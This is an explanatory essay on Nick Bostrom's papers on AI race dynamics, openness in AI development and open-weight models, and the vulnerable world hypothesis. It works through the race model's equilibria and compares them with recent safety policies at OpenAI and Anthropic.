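# Nick Bostrom's papers on AI races, openness, vulnerable worlds and policy for superintelligence

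## The four papers and the model of a race to build AI

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at Oxford University that studied large questions about the human future, including the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005, and it had around 40 staff at its peak. Anders Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) gives an insider's account of its end. The university's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020 and declined in late 2023 to renew the remaining contracts. FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

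Four papers that Bostrom wrote there, two of them with colleagues, deal with how the world should handle very powerful technology:

- *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is a mathematical model of rival teams that cut corners on safety in order to finish first. FHI issued it as a technical report, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016.
- *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, by Bostrom alone, is about whether developers should publish their code and findings. It began as a 2016 working paper and came out in *Global Policy* in 2017.
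- *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, also by Bostrom alone, is about technologies that could wreck civilization by default. A working paper of 2018 preceded the *Global Policy* version of 2019.
- *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI: A Vector Field Approach*, with Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn, lists what a good policy for advanced AI should achieve. Drafts go back to 2016, and the final text is a book chapter of 2020.

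The papers share the premise that superintelligence may arrive and could be catastrophic. Superintelligence is general AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive abilities across a very wide range of fields. At the extreme, it poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's future potential. Two problems make a good outcome difficult. The control problem is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend. The political problem is how to ensure that those whom advanced AI empowers use it for the common good. Solving the control problem would not solve the political problem, because a tyrant could use a perfectly obedient AI. A singleton might settle the political question, for better or worse. It is a world order with one coordinated decision-making agency at the highest level, democratic or not.

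### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. It assumes that a safe AI is possible but takes longer to build. Each team has a random capability, uniformly distributed between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the other teams' precautions.

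A team that drops all precautions gains exactly one point of score, so µ measures how much ability matters compared with skipping precautions. At µ = 2, the best possible team leads the worst possible one by two points, twice what the weaker team could gain by dropping all precautions. At µ = 0.1, ability hardly matters, and the team that takes the fewest precautions wins.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

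"Racing to the Precipice" then derives the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team gains by changing only its own choice. This equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. "Racing to the Precipice" describes this as close to the position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew their resources but had little idea how hard the problem was. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, more than losing to an equally careful rival. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases the reduction adds ε to the risk of disaster. Gain and loss balance when se/µ = 1/n, so **s = µ/(en)**.

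If each team knows its own capability x but not the others', the same kind of reasoning gives a safety level of **s(x) = x/(en − e + 1)**, so weaker teams take fewer precautions. They never cut precautions enough to overtake a stronger team, so the most capable team always wins. The danger comes from races in which even that team is weak and therefore takes few precautions.

If all capabilities are public, only the top two teams matter. Say the leader is ahead by a margin Δ and chooses safety s. To overtake, the runner-up has to drop its own safety just below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the runner-up gets s(1 − e). It is indifferent when s − Δ = s(1 − e), which rearranges to **s = Δ/e**. A leader any more careful than this would tempt the runner-up to jump ahead. The leader can therefore be only as careful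 as its margin allows, and in a dead heat it takes no precautions at all. (Publishing code tends to shrink the margin, one of Bostrom's concerns in the openness paper.)

In all three cases safety stops at 1 where the formula would take it higher.

### What raises the risk

Averaging over all the capabilities that the teams might draw gives the overall chance of disaster. These values follow from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues:

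| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (µ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 0.047 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.27 |

The top row can be checked by hand. With no information, s = 2/(1 × 2) = 1, so there is no risk. With private information, each team plays s = x/2. The higher of two draws from 0 to 2 averages 4/3, so the winner's safety averages 2/3 and the risk is 1/3. With public information, the winner's safety equals its lead over the other team, capped at 1. This averages 7/12, so the risk is 5/12.

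Going from two teams to five raises the risk in that row to 60% or more, regardless of what the teams know. Halving enmity roughly halves the risk in the two cases where there was any. These results lead to the paper's practical advice, summed up as "Friendly teams make friendly AIs," which is to build trust between rivals, share discoveries, merge projects, and steer research towards approaches where recklessness gives little advantage.

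Armstrong and colleagues write in their abstract that danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities and their own, a finding that caught people's attention. The first three rows of the table are consistent with this, but the fourth contradicts it, with public information safer than private (0.67 against 0.78).

This result isn't limited to one setting. Whenever µ is smaller than e, the formulas make public information safer than private information at every enmity below 1, and the two tie at exactly 1. With two teams and e = 0.5, private information becomes safer only once µ passes about 1.67. This is because lowering enmity improves safety more when capabilities are public. Halving e from 1 to 0.5 doubles the leader's safety, Δ/e, wherever the cap does not bind, while with two private teams it only shrinks the divisor from 2 to 1.5. "Racing to the Precipice" does say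 this in the body of the paper. The narrower claim that total ignorance is never worse than either kind of knowledge holds throughout the model.

The rule that more teams mean more danger also has an exception. In the last two rows, going from two teams to five lowers the risk under private information from 4.7% to 4.0%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and with more teams, the best one is less likely to be weak. Under public information, the same change more than doubles the risk because a close second place becomes more likely. Whether the model supports an argument for or against more competitors therefore depends on what those competitors know about each other.

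### Luck, repeated play and unequal stakes

In the journal version, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) say that their advice holds if their results persist in more realistic models, and some of the results do.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the 2013 set-up for two rival states but add luck. A higher score no longer guarantees victory but makes it more likely, to a degree set by a parameter m, which they call decisiveness. State 1 wins with probability exp(mk₁)/(exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)), where k₁ and k₂ are the two states' scores. At m = 0, each state has an even chance of winning. As m grows without limit, the results approach those of the 2013 model, in which the leader's safety is Δ/e and the runner-up's is (1 − e)Δ/e.

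Decisive races are usually more dangerous, as one would expect, because when a small lead settles the race, it is worth skimping slightly on safety to get one. Luck also reverses the information result. In a simulation with µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, public information is riskier than private information only when m is above about 6. Under public information, the danger comes from near-ties, where a slight gain in speed decides the race. Luck makes that gain matter much less, so both sides quickly take fewer risks. Under private information, the danger comes from weak states that gamble, and a little luck does not change their calculation much. Not knowing even one's own capability is still at least as safe as knowing it privately, but this is the least useful of the findings, because no regulator can keep developers from knowing their own capability.

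Emery-Xu and colleagues offer the missile race of the 1950s as a case where secrecy caused harm. Khrushchev boasted of Soviet missile production, the US Air Force privately concluded that it was far behind, and the United States rushed to build missiles. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The example illustrates the mechanism well enough, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose it for that purpose, so it is not a test of the model. They also have no direct measure of decisiveness, so they infer it from how confident the participants sounded.

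They relax two further assumptions. In the 2013 model, only the winner's precautions count. If the loser also runs dangerous tests along the way, each side gets less of the benefit of its own caution, so both take fewer precautions and the risk rises. The 2013 model also assumes that a disaster is equally bad for everyone. With autocracies in mind, they consider states that would mind it less. Those states cut more corners, and a more cautious state racing against them takes fewer precautions than it would against a state like itself.

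The model still assumes that enmity is the same on both sides and that each unit of safety takes away an equal amount of speed. The second assumption deserves more doubt than it usually gets, at least for AI. A system that ignores instructions or leaks its users' data is a worse product as well as a more dangerous one, so a developer would want to fix it even without a rival. The model therefore applies only to the part of safety that does nothing for the developer except slow it down. That part may still matter most, for instance months of testing on a finished system that customers are waiting for.

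The 2013 race also happens only once, so each team picks a level of safety and has no chance to react, bargain or catch up. In that model, a bigger lead under public information always means more safety. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, let the rivals move over time and find that this holds when enmity is low. Between bitter rivals, however, a wide gap is more dangerous, and a laggard that catches up can lower the risk to everyone. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, find that the leader and the laggard can sometimes strike a deal in which the laggard stays out of one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact holds without an outside enforcer, but when the prize for coming first is large, it works only for certain sizes of gap. Armstrong and colleagues had mentioned such agreements as a hope, but their model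 cannot include them because the race happens only once.

Talk about an AI race can also be dangerous. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote a 2018 conference paper on the rhetoric and risks of such a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that if states come to believe that progress is fast and certain, they will act as though m were high and cut corners, even if the belief is false. Their example of possible hype, the excitement over large language models, looks like a poor choice now, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

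### Rivals in the laboratories' own rules

All of this is theory, and it should be checked against how AI companies behave. Two of the leading companies have safety rules that take their competitors into account.

In April 2025, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, revised its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out the safeguards it requires before it deploys a dangerous model. Under the heading "Marginal risk", OpenAI allows itself to lower a requirement if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, then judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and quoted, among others, Max Tegmark of the Future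 of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk. The framework was still in force a year later, when OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

The clause resembles the 2013 race in letting a company relax its safeguards because a rival has, but it would also make sense for a company with no enmity. A leader with no enmity (e = 0) and a margin of 0.2 might face a rival that has set its safety at 0.3 for reasons of its own. If the leader insists on full precautions, it loses the race and the chance of disaster is 70%. If it cuts its safety to just under 0.5, it wins and the chance is about 50%. The leader has then reduced the risk by relaxing its safeguards, while keeping them above its rival's level. In the equilibrium with enmity, the leader also stays above the runner-up. Both cases therefore meet OpenAI's last condition, that its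 safeguards stay above its rival's. The condition about overall risk would distinguish the two cases, if anyone outside the company could check it.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the more telling case because it withdrew a commitment. In 2023, the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. (GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, began as a team at FHI.) The third version, which Anthropic (2026) released on 24 February, no longer includes that unconditional promise. Semafor, citing *TIME*, reported one executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

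The July 2026 text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the reasoning at more length. If one developer stops to add protections and the others carry on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic adds that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. An appendix makes Anthropic's caution depend on its position relative to competitors. If it has a highly capable model, roughly one that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". This is very close to s = Δ/e, except that caution changes at a threshold instead of rising steadily with the lead. If instead all the relevant competitors can show strong protections, Anthropic undertakes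 to match or exceed them, and to delay until it does. This is more like the way out of the race that Armstrong and colleagues hoped for, since each developer's caution then supports the others'.

Anthropic gave up a safety commitment and named its competitors as the reason. This is the best evidence in these documents for the model, but it falls some way short of proof. The commitment was a promise about future conduct, and Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even in cases the appendix does not cover. There may also be another reason for the change. Zvi Mowshowitz's critical account, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, thought that making such specific commitments had been a strategic error. The policy's changelog gives this explanation some support, because Anthropic had been loosening detailed requirements since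 2024 on the grounds that the science of testing models was too immature for them. The clauses are therefore consistent with the model's mechanism but do not show that it was operating. Showing that would require an example of a particular safeguard that a company dropped when a rival drew close and would otherwise have kept.

A pause at OpenAI in 2026 is hard to count for or against the race model without an independent estimate of how far ahead OpenAI thought it was. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks. It tightened its security controls and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them, while other development went on. A laboratory in a pure race to the bottom would not have taken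 these precautions or told its rivals how capable its next model was. A laboratory with a comfortable lead might have, and s = Δ/e predicts that it would.

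## Openness in AI development and open-weight models

In the race model, a leading team can be only as cautious as its lead allows, so anything that shrinks the lead, such as publishing research, is a safety problem. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom considers whether developers should publish anyway.

By openness he normally means putting all relevant source code into the public domain as promptly as is practical, and publishing freely about algorithms and scientific ideas. Most leading developers were already fairly open in this sense when he wrote. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu presented their work at conferences and gave away software for building machine-learning systems. They could have gone further, for instance by putting always-on webcams and microphones in the laboratory. Openness is therefore a matter of degree. It also comes in several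 forms, and Bostrom judges them differently:

| What the developer shares | Bostrom's verdict |
|---|---|
| Science and source code | Good in the near term, dangerous close to the arrival of superintelligence |
| Data | Much the same, with privacy as an added complication; many data sets suit only one application |
| Safety techniques and risk analysis | Good, provided that not too much else leaks out along the way |
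| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed: society can prepare better, but rivals may race harder |
| Goals, values and governance | Generally welcome, since it builds trust and favours projects with widely attractive aims |

The list does not include model weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training. Anyone who has them can run the finished model and adapt it. Bostrom does not analyse their release, and it fits none of his categories well. Someone with only the source code still has to pay for the training, whereas someone with the weights gets the result of the training, though the developer may keep its data and methods secret. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves the term "open source" for models released with their training data and code as well as their weights. Few models are released this way. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a report by an advocate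 of open models, finds that none of the sixteen notable releases it covers includes the data recipe required by the standard definition of open source.

### Faster progress, now and later

The short-term case for openness is that sharing an algorithm spreads existing techniques at very little cost, since one person's use of it doesn't limit anyone else's. Bostrom expects the effect to be positive but small, because so much was already public.

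Incentives matter over periods long enough for new research. A firm that cannot profit from its ideas has less reason to pay for them, an argument Bostrom traces to the economist Joseph Schumpeter. He also gives several reasons why firms would keep investing. Doing research builds the skill needed to follow other people's research. Copying takes time, which gives the originator a short head start. A firm can give away software and sell support for it. The best young researchers also prefer employers that let them publish.

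Bostrom concludes that it is unclear whether requiring every developer to be open would speed up progress or slow it down. A single laboratory that chose to be more open would probably speed it up, at least in basic research. Even this is uncertain, because in a growth model by the economist Gilles Saint-Paul, free innovation sometimes crowds out more commercial innovation than it adds. Current prices lend this concern some support. In September 2026, Mozilla reported that the best open model scored three points below the leading closed model on a capability index and cost 60% as much. A developer that spends heavily to get ahead has to recover the money before a model nearly as good becomes cheap.

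If openness does bring superintelligence sooner, even a modest change in the date could matter a great deal to people now alive, because almost 1% of the human population dies each year. The world would also have less time to solve the control problem, and openness would probably speed up safety research less than other AI research, because safety research was already fairly open. On the other hand, superintelligence might arrive in time to prevent some other catastrophe, such as a nuclear war. Bostrom gives these effects limited weight because a little more openness would not change the date by much.

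### Losing the option to pause

Bostrom's main argument is that openness makes the AI race closer. Developers differ in their algorithms, data and computing power. If they all have the same algorithms, or even the same code, only data and computing power separate them, so more developers end up near the front and the leader's margin narrows.

Suppose the leader has a fully functional AI but needs six more months to design and test its controls. Nobody could have done this work earlier, because it depends on the details of the finished system. A leader that is a year ahead can finish the work and still launch first. If it is only two months ahead and waits to finish the work, a rival overtakes it in the third month, and the delay may only let the rival decide whether to launch without adequate controls.

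That rival might be careful too, but the leader has to worry about every developer close enough to catch up. If each has, say, an independent 10% chance of being willing to proceed without adequate safeguards, the chance that at least one will be willing is 27% with three developers and 88% with twenty. A larger group also finds it harder to agree to wait.

The same problem arises if making an AI safe also makes it perform worse. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer using the safe AI would lose a close race, but one with a large enough lead could accept the slower speed for a while and use the time to find better controls or reach a global agreement to prevent the launch of the unsafe version.

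Bostrom doubts that a close race would help with control, though some people hope that many AIs of similar ability could keep one another in check. AIs built from shared code may share a flaw. A balance of power among AIs would also not necessarily favour humans, and he observes that the existence of many competing humans did little to help the other hominid species.

The argument about pausing depends on timing. If superintelligence is still far off, whatever a laboratory publishes today would have spread by the final stage of the race anyway, so publishing it now does little harm. Bostrom accepts this and concludes that people who oppose openness late in the race may reasonably favour it early on.

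### What openness offers in return

Bostrom grants openness some real advantages. A closer race makes it less likely that a small group captures the future. Outsiders may also improve safety work. It is easier to fool oneself about the safety of one's own AI than about its abilities, because abilities get tested all the time, so an outside view should correct more errors about safety. Outsiders may be more altruistic as well, though an unusually altruistic laboratory would find the opposite. (Bostrom adds that most laboratories will think they are unusually altruistic.)

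Openness could also serve as a promise to share. If developers expect to benefit fully from advanced AI even when a rival builds it, they have less reason to put speed before safety. In the terms of the race model, the promise lowers enmity. But a laboratory cannot credibly make this promise by being open now if it can close later. This is a problem for anyone who wants to be open early and closed late, because early openness sacrifices little only if the laboratory can reverse it.

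Whether these advantages outweigh the danger depends partly on whose interests count. If future generations count equally, existential risk dominates, and Bostrom judges a closer race to be harmful on balance. People who give priority to those now alive have more reason to favor openness. Those now alive would gain if superintelligence arrived sooner, and a closer race would probably spread the benefits more widely. A superintelligent civilization might be so rich that even a small share of its resources would give a person nearly everything they could use. Getting a share at all would then matter far more to that person than its size.

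### Large groups and lone researchers

It is less clear than it seems that openness keeps small groups from winning. Bostrom shows why in a footnote, using a model he calls too simple to be realistic. Suppose an AI needs k key ideas, and a researcher finds each one independently at a rate of r per year. Someone who works alone for y years finds any given idea with probability p = 1 − e^(−ry), and all k with probability p^k. A group of n people who share their findings only with each other finds each idea with a higher probability, q = 1 − e^(−nry). The group is therefore (q/p)^k times as likely as the lone researcher to find all k ideas.

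Take a group of ten, and a period in which each person can expect to find 0.1 of each idea. This gives p ≈ 0.095 and q ≈ 0.632:

| Ideas needed (k) | Lone researcher succeeds | Closed group of ten succeeds | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 63% | 6.6 |
| 2 | 0.9% | 40% | 44 |
| 3 | 0.09% | 25% | about 290 |

Under openness, everyone works from the same stock of ideas, and the winner is whoever adds the last one. A group of ten is then about ten times as likely to win as one person, however many ideas came before. With three ideas, openness cuts the group's advantage from about 290 to about 10. (The closed figure for a single idea is below 10 only because it compares the chances of success within a fixed period, not the chances of finishing first.)

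If ideas are the bottleneck, openness helps what Bostrom calls the "guy in a garage" and makes capture by a small group more likely. If computing power is the bottleneck, openness helps whoever owns the computers, mostly people who are already rich and powerful. Bostrom could not tell which it would be. Computing power now looks like the bottleneck, because an individual could not build a model as large as Kimi K3, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot. It has nearly 3 trillion parameters, and the White House accused Moonshot in July 2026 of using banned Nvidia chips, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

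### OpenAI's change of policy

OpenAI's founders had a political reason for putting openness in the organization's name. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). He proposed a non-profit through which the technology would belong to the world. A month later he wrote in another email that a future with AI spread among individuals seemed safest (TechEmails, *Elon Musk and OpenAI*). Musk also argued publicly that if everyone had AI, no small group could use it to dominate.

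OpenAI planned to become less open almost from the start. On 2 January 2016, weeks after the launch, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever wrote to the other founders that AI might improve very suddenly. He reasoned that if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware. As AI came closer, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". Musk agreed, according to emails that OpenAI published in response to his lawsuit (Fortune, 2024). For the time being, Sutskever thought sharing everything was the right strategy "for recruitment purposes" (also quoted in VentureBeat).

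This is the policy of opening early and closing late, and it had the weakness that Bostrom describes. Anyone who took OpenAI's early publications as a promise to keep publishing was relying on something its founders had privately decided against. Sutskever took the name to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it exists. That is a promise to share the gains, and it needs a guarantee other than open publication. OpenAI was more candid in its 2018 Charter, which said that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing and make sharing safety research more important. This position is close to Bostrom's ranking of the forms of openness.

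The emails show that self-interest was part of the case for openness from the start, since publishing helped OpenAI hire. They don't make clear how much of the later secrecy was due to caution rather than commercial interest. OpenAI's retreat from openness was also incomplete. In August 2025 it released the weights of gpt-oss, a model Lambert includes in his timeline of important open-weight models.

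### The dispute over open weights

Supporters of open weights point to people whom a commercial service would not reach. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal. Opponents point out that a developer cannot take a model back once people have downloaded it. Viktoriya Krakovna raised this kind of objection in *Clopen AI* (2016), before large language models existed. Drawing partly on Bostrom's paper, she argued that papers and data are fairly safe to share because it is hard to rebuild a system from them, but that releasing everything needed to run a general AI would let anyone with enough computing power run it, with no easy way to shut it down. Releasing weights is much closer to the release she warned against.

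Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued in a 2023 GovAI report that the risks of openly releasing some highly capable models might soon outweigh the benefits, and that developers could secure many of those benefits in other ways. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2024 that open models should be judged by their marginal risk, meaning how much they add to what people can already do with closed models and the internet, and that there was not yet enough research to measure it.

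The marginal risk depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures this lag as the number of days between a publicly available closed model first scoring as high as the open model and the open model's weights becoming public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on 1 December. The lag has not followed a steady trend, since Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025.

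Other measures show longer lags. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a larger gap in hacking ability. Earlier, *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. The private benchmarks may give the more accurate estimate, because developers can tune their models to public ones.

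These margins are small compared with Bostrom's example. If a closed leader stopped for six months and Moonshot kept up its pace, an open model would catch up after about two months by Raschka's measure, though on the private benchmarks it might not catch up until after the pause. This comparison probably overstates how much open models constrain the leader, because laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, as Raschka notes, and followers might slow down without a leader to learn from. The nearest rival may also be another closed laboratory.

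The lags also don't show that openness made the race close. Moonshot had to train its own models, whatever it learned from others. The Decoder reported that Moonshot has since published K3's weights with a technical report and parts of its infrastructure code, which makes the next follower's job easier. This release combines weights with the science and code that Bostrom was worried about.

Moonshot was more careful with K3.1 Pro. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data so that the model would not extend what freely available models can do in this area. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, reported by Constantin, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%. The cuts doubled the failure rate but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, which had solved 33.3%. Moonshot also argues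 that open weights help defenders because more organisations can check their own software, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026).

Moonshot met its own standard. DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so the uncut version of K3.1 Pro would have raised the limit, but the released version does not. The standard is weak, though, because under it, as under OpenAI's clause on marginal risk, the least careful developer sets the level for everyone, and each new release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Someone with enough computing power and skill could also presumably train the missing abilities back in, since K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training, as Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains, and K3's weights have been public since July.

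### Publishing the capability and hiding the method

Bostrom's separate verdicts are useful only if a developer can be open in one respect without revealing much in another. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) is a good test of whether this is possible. Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, extensive access to private data. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was doing part of the research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports a wide plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times.

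Anthropic let METR publish this conclusion but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". As a result, the public learned how fast Anthropic was moving but very little about how it was doing so. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

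Outsiders learned more from this arrangement than they would have from Anthropic alone. In August the company had publicly described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its private estimate was just below two and that it thought a higher figure plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought that the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's role resembled one that Bostrom had suggested in a footnote, though METR monitored one organisation, while Bostrom had suggested that a trusted neutral party monitor progress at several and help them to coordinate.

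Publishing the conclusion without the methods means readers have to trust METR, because they cannot see the best evidence. Withholding the methods also doesn't reduce the other danger in Bostrom's table, that developers race harder when they learn of a rival's capabilities. AP (2026) reported the finding amid calls for a slowdown, and governments that want one now have a better idea of how urgent it is, but Anthropic's competitors have the same figure and may speed up in response.

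## The vulnerable world hypothesis and its critics

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. Balls cannot be returned to the urn, and discoveries, like downloaded model weights, are hard to take back. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest have been various shades of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

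Bostrom's main example is a thought experiment he calls "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom supposes that it had needed only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard would want to keep this secret, but he could hardly persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. A government could close the physics departments, but the expelled students would try to guess the reason. It could also try to confiscate all the glass and batteries, though it would probably lack the political support until a few cities had been destroyed. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon the cities and live with informers, police raids and harsh penalties for owning banned materials. In the pessimistic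 one, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can build a bomb any more.

### What the hypothesis claims

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilization sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

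- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even where more than 99% of the population strongly disapproves of the act.
- **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when vital national security interests are at stake.
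- **Diverse motivations.** Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few actors would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

Devastation means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than 50% lasting over a decade. That death toll, as a share of population, is more than double that of both world wars and the Spanish flu combined. Bostrom deliberately sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to know when the danger would justify drastic remedies, and people might reasonably accept those to prevent something well short of extinction.

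Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Even if it is true, civilization is not necessarily doomed. The world could still achieve what he calls stabilization by changing the default condition enough to prevent the catastrophe.

### Four types of vulnerability

| Type | What goes wrong in the default condition | Bostrom's example |
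|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | A technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will very probably devastate civilization | Easy nukes |
| Type-2a | Powerful actors are able to devastate civilization and have incentives to do it | Safe first strike: the nuclear power that attacks first escapes retaliation |
| Type-2b | A great many actors have incentives to do slight damage, and the damage adds up | Worse global warming: temperatures rise by 15 or 20°C instead of 3°C |
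| Type-0 | A technology carries a hidden risk, and discovering it leads by default to accidental devastation | Surprising strangelets: a physics experiment converts the planet into strange matter |

Whether a technology creates a Type-1 vulnerability depends on both how easy it is to use and how much destruction it can cause. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if the same effort could start a pandemic that killed billions, civilization would probably last only a few years. The "easy nukes" scenario counts as Type-1, even though no single person could destroy civilization, because hundreds of people would each destroy a city without needing to coordinate.

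In the Type-2 cases, people with ordinary motives can cause the catastrophe. During the Cold War, missile submarines helped guarantee that either side could retaliate, so striking first offered little protection. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches were hard to detect. Two governments that both preferred peace might then have gone to war because each feared the other would attack first.

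The line between an accident and a failure to cooperate is less clear, and it matters a good deal for AI. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the American bomb project, wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues correctly calculated that it would not. In 1954 American scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons for a test called Castle Bravo and got 15, because they had misjudged how part of the fuel would behave. Bostrom imagines a world, "Castle Bravissimo", in which the calculation about the atmosphere was wrong instead.

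Suppose the physicists had found a 1% chance that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere and needed another ten years to settle the matter. They would have wanted to wait but feared that Hitler would not. If they had gone ahead and the atmosphere had ignited, nobody would have intended it, but they would have taken the risk because they had a rival. Bostrom classes this case, where the harm is probabilistic and falls on everyone, as Type-2a. He reserves Type-0 for bad luck, where the key actors would have gone ahead even if they had been adequately coordinated.

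### The argument for surveillance and global governance

Bostrom reaches his best-known conclusion by elimination. If the hypothesis is true, civilization can restrict technology, change people's motives, or fill the gaps in policing and governance.

Bostrom counts ideas and institutions as technologies too, so stopping technological development would mean stopping nearly all invention. He thinks this would itself be an existential catastrophe. Differential technological development instead means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented, it helps to have the defense before the weapon. But if destruction is still easier than protection once technology has fully matured, this approach can only delay the danger.

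Narrower measures have similar gaps. Scientists elsewhere can rediscover a secret. Restricting materials works for uranium but not for glass, and the threat of punishment does not deter someone who is willing to die.

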